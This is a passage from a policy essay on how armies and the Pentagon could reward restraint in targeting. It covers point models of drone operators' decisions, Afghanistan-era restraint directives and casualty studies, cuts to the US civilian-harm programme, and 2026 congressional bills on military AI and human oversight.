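One option is for staff to log every strike they decline, with the reason, and for superiors to give them credit for it. But a unit could then nominate weak targets just to reject them.

The credit would also have to be very large to change decisions. In the earlier model of a drone operator, with a reward of 6 points (R), a penalty of 60 (C) and a 5 percent chance of discovery (q), firing paid above 33 percent certainty. Suppose the army adds H points when a later check confirms that the man he spared was a civilian, and a is the chance that anyone makes that check. Firing now pays only when

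p > (qC + aH) / (R + qC + aH)

Raising the threshold to 83 percent requires aH to equal 27 points. If checkers examine one refusal in ten, H is 270 points, or 45 times the value of a kill. A crew could then earn the most points by flying over fields and declining to shoot farmers.

Checking strikes works better than rewarding refusals. Discovering half of all wrongful killings would raise the threshold for striking just as much, and crews would gain nothing by inventing refusals.

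Verified civilian harm is closer to what an army wants to reduce. But a unit can improve its figures by discouraging verification or by reporting dead civilians as fighters. Hospital records and other outside figures make this harder. Even an honest count is unreliable for small numbers of strikes. Suppose a careful unit wrongly kills civilians in 2 percent of its strikes and a careless unit in 6 percent. After 20 strikes, the careful unit has a 67 percent chance of having no such deaths on its record, and the careless unit has a 29 percent chance, so a prize for clean records would often go to careless units.

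The best measure of restraint is probably a later check of a random sample of approved targets, chosen by a separate team. The team would establish whether each target was what the file described and, if not, whether the staff could have known better at the time. Without the second question, the army would punish staff for bad luck. The team should also check rejected targets, because otherwise staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything doubtful, even if real launchers escaped. Staff could still fill their files with justifications, which are easy to generate with software, and a commander could pick lenient checkers.

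Some kinds of restraint are easier to secure than others. Ukraine can reward captures because prisoners are easy to count. Software can lock an outdated target file, and designers can train a machine to request approval before it fires.

### A medal for holding fire

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that allowed air and artillery attacks on homes only under narrow conditions. He warned that troops could win battles and still lose the war if they killed civilians and turned the population against them. The directive preserved the right of self-defence, but its limits were stricter than the law of war required.

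Officers could get around them. Two months later, a German colonel had US aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. To get the aircraft, he reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. The pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd around the tankers, but he refused. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that he had believed everyone there was an insurgent.

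In spring 2010 McChrystal's headquarters considered honouring troops for "courageous restraint", which meant accepting some danger to themselves to avoid harming civilians. Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, had proposed the idea. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large American veterans' organisation, objected that such an award would lead to more deaths and encourage an enemy who already hid among civilians.

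NATO never created the medal. McChrystal lost his command that June for unrelated reasons. In August his successor, General David Petraeus, issued a new directive that kept limits on force but put more emphasis on self-defence. He also barred lower commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, because some had made the rules stricter than McChrystal intended. Pressure for restraint can also go too far if officers think superiors will blame them only for civilian deaths.

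The proposed medal had one advantage over points because a medal rewards a particular act that witnesses can describe and superiors can judge, so nobody has to count refusals. It would probably not have changed many decisions directly, but troops would have learned from it what their leaders admired.

### Does restraint cost soldiers' lives?

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The number fell even as the foreign force grew and the fighting worsened. This fits the view that the limits saved civilians, but commanders also changed training and tactics in those years, which may explain part of the decline.

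Critics of the limits pointed to American deaths, which rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. But the number of US troops roughly tripled in that time, so deaths per soldier changed much less than the total. Many of the troops also moved into Taliban strongholds. Neither side's figures isolate the effect of the limits.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence. After a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians, the average district had about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks. Restraint can therefore protect troops as well as civilians, but the patrol that holds fire takes the risk now, and a different patrol may benefit a month later. The first patrol has little reason to hold back unless its commanders value that later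 benefit.

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) found a similar effect in Vietnam, where bombing hamlets increased communist activity. A US computer program combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet and rounded the score. Aircraft bombed hamlets just below a rounding threshold more often than nearly identical ones just above it, so comparing the two groups resembles an experiment.

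Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to the others. Killing civilians does not always strengthen the enemy, but it is unlawful and wrong even where it suppresses attacks.

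All of these wars were insurgencies, in which the population could help either side, so the results are less relevant to strikes on Iran's navy or on Russian infantry in a trench. How much a delay endangers troops also depends on the kind of attack. Soldiers in a platoon under fire may die if a strike is delayed, while a drone crew waiting for a junior militant to leave home usually risks only losing the target.

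The Pentagon's inspector general reports that senior officials of the Joint Staff and the regional commands expected cuts to the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm to cause failed strikes, prolong conflicts and increase the risk to US personnel (DoD OIG, 2026). They also warned that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions. Some critics argue the opposite, that restraint prolongs a war by letting the enemy recover. The officials' views are professional judgements, and the report gives no measurements to support them, but they come from people responsible for winning wars.

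### Restraint as part of a soldier's identity

Most soldiers hold fire without expecting any reward. The International Committee of the Red Cross examined why in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). An earlier Red Cross study, in 2004, had emphasised orders, training and discipline. The 2018 study also covered armed groups with looser chains of command, where orders from the top may not reach the fighters. It looked at the Australian and Philippine armies, the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, armed groups in Mali and cattle-keeping communities in South Sudan.

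The study found that training in the law of war works better when it is intensive and when soldiers practise it under conditions that resemble combat. But soldiers also learn from each other, through marching songs, initiation rituals and the jokes their sergeants laugh at, and this can strengthen or undo the official lessons. The study concludes that the law has more influence when trainers connect it to values the fighters already hold. A soldier who thinks that shooting a prisoner would disgrace him and his unit has a more lasting reason to hold fire than fear of punishment.

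This kind of restraint does not depend on discovery. In the drone operator's case, a conscience worth 27 points raised the threshold as much as a 270-point bonus that checkers confirm one time in ten, and it gives nobody a reason to invent refusals. But it is harder to measure, because much of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and soldiers who say they would spare a prisoner may behave differently after losing a friend. Leaders can also weaken these norms. Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*.

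### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The United States began its most ambitious attempt to dedicate staff and money to restraint in 2022, after press investigations of mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was to complete by the end of September 2025. The plan placed specialists in the regional commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

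Fadel and Bowman (2026) explain in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the specialists watched who went in and out of a building to check that it was a headquarters and not a school. The specialists also considered whether a smaller bomb would do. "Red teams" challenged the assumptions behind a target, and other staff assessed reports of harm after a strike. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the Pentagon had divided the work by giving the checking to people who gained nothing from strikes.

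By the end of 2024 the department had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. The inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly met six or seven of the 11 objectives (the report gives both figures) and partly met the rest.

Slow hiring had already delayed the programme, and its steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Offices reported their own progress in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff disputes this and says it verified the reports.

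The programme also had no agreed measure of success. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended setting performance goals and measures because some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon, still under Austin, rejected the recommendation, so the programme had no figures for harm prevented when new leaders questioned its value.

In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but offices acted as if he had. They reassigned staff, stopped holding steering committee meetings and ended funding for a database of civilian harm. One official told the inspector general that he did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

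The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* draws on the centre's annual report, which lists 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of that year. The nine were seven civilians and two members of the military, so Just Security's year-end figure of seven may count only the civilians.

Hegseth had asked his commanders about the cuts early in 2025. ProPublica reports that he offered them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most, and two refused all three. Central Command wanted to keep its full team of 16 and warned that cuts would mean "decreased efficiency of U.S. lethal operations". So commanders who were judged on military results wanted to keep staff who checked their targets.

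In the evaluation, published on 13 May 2026, the inspector general found that the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives by the deadline and might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security goes further and says the department is violating the law.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had replied in December 2025 that the department was complying because it had appointed the senior official the law calls for and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and wanted the centre and the policy to reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". DoD OIG answered that the law also gives the official and the centre specific tasks, and it left the matter unresolved. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that a department spokesperson later said the department "remains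 committed" to its responsibilities for civilian harm and considers civilians in all phases of planning.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. This is plausible because the programme's work included checking old intelligence, and old intelligence apparently led to the strike on the school at Minab. But many of these officials had worked on the programme or supported it, and nobody has compared similar strikes with and without its specialists. Another official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have ignored even a fully staffed centre.

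By the end of August 2026, Pentagon officials were considering a partial revival. Fadel and Bowman report that the whole programme had shrunk to about two dozen people and might grow to about 70, but that Hegseth had not yet approved the plan.

### Faster checks and missing records

While the centre was losing staff, it developed the Maven map layer and the AI assistant described earlier. A defence official told The Intercept that the map layer provides a "better layer of protection", and several Army units have asked for the assistant.

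To find out whether the assistant's assessments are good as well as fast, someone would have to compare its predictions with what happened to civilians after real strikes. The abandoned database was meant to hold that information. The Army dropped it unfinished after tests found it unusable, and the Pentagon has not replaced it. The assistant also depends on people to keep its data current, and the commands have lost most of the specialists who mapped where civilians live and work. It would not have saved the school if it had been summarizing a ten-year-old map.

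Checks after a strike can be hasty too. In May 2026 senators asked Admiral Cooper of Central Command about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said his command had not looked into them. Just Security recounts that five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing them, and that only the strike at Minab matched a US attack. He may be right, since many of the reported incidents could be Israeli strikes. But a command's assessment of its own strikes, made in a weekend under pressure from Congress, cannot establish that.

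### What would the bills in Congress change?

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its requirements for human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* summarises other rules that senators have proposed in separate bills. The table compares the main proposals with the incentives that affect targeting.

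| Proposal | How it could support restraint | How pressure for strikes could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how a target was selected (committee bill; a similar rule in Adam Schiff's bill) | Makes wrongful strikes easier to discover | Staff fill the file with software-written reasons and don't log refusals |
| Repository of failures and near misses (committee bill) | Lets a unit show that it caught an error | A unit that reports looks worse than one that keeps quiet |
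| Protection for whistleblowers (Schiff) | Lowers the cost of objecting | Superiors can still promote those who don't object |
| New review after significant changes to the AI (Schiff) | Covers a replaced or retrained model | A headquarters lowers the cut-off score and calls it a setting |
| Senior approval for "high-consequence actions" (Kirsten Gillibrand) | Brings in someone less attached to the target | Staff describe the action as less consequential |
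| Human authorisation for lethal autonomous strikes (Elissa Slotkin) | Stops a machine from deciding alone | An officer approves in 20 seconds |

The records and the repository are the most promising, because they could supply the evidence for random checks. They would do more if Congress also required staff to log the targets they rejected, and if people outside the command ran the checks. Whistleblower protection would help an analyst who sees a bad target approved, but she would still need a reason to spend an hour looking for the problem.

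O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law, so that the administration could not remove people from the kill chain. This would make the existing policy harder to weaken, but the policy would still not cover software that only recommends targets. Schiff's bill also applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it might not cover a list of addresses from Maven.

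None of these proposals, as the Arms Control Association and MeriTalk describe them, would change how the military evaluates officers or units. The committee's bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would make one office responsible for testing whether AI systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

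Money for the civilian-harm programme might do more to change incentives, because it would pay people to look for reasons not to strike. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the programme needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for the 2026 budget year, and the 2027 request appears to include no money for it. Just Security recommends that Congress fund specific posts and require a civilian-harm official in every operational command. It also recommends that the Pentagon move the centre to the Joint Staff from the Army, which has asked to give it up.

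The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version has stalled since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), although staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire, and the Democratic majorities elected in November will have to start again.
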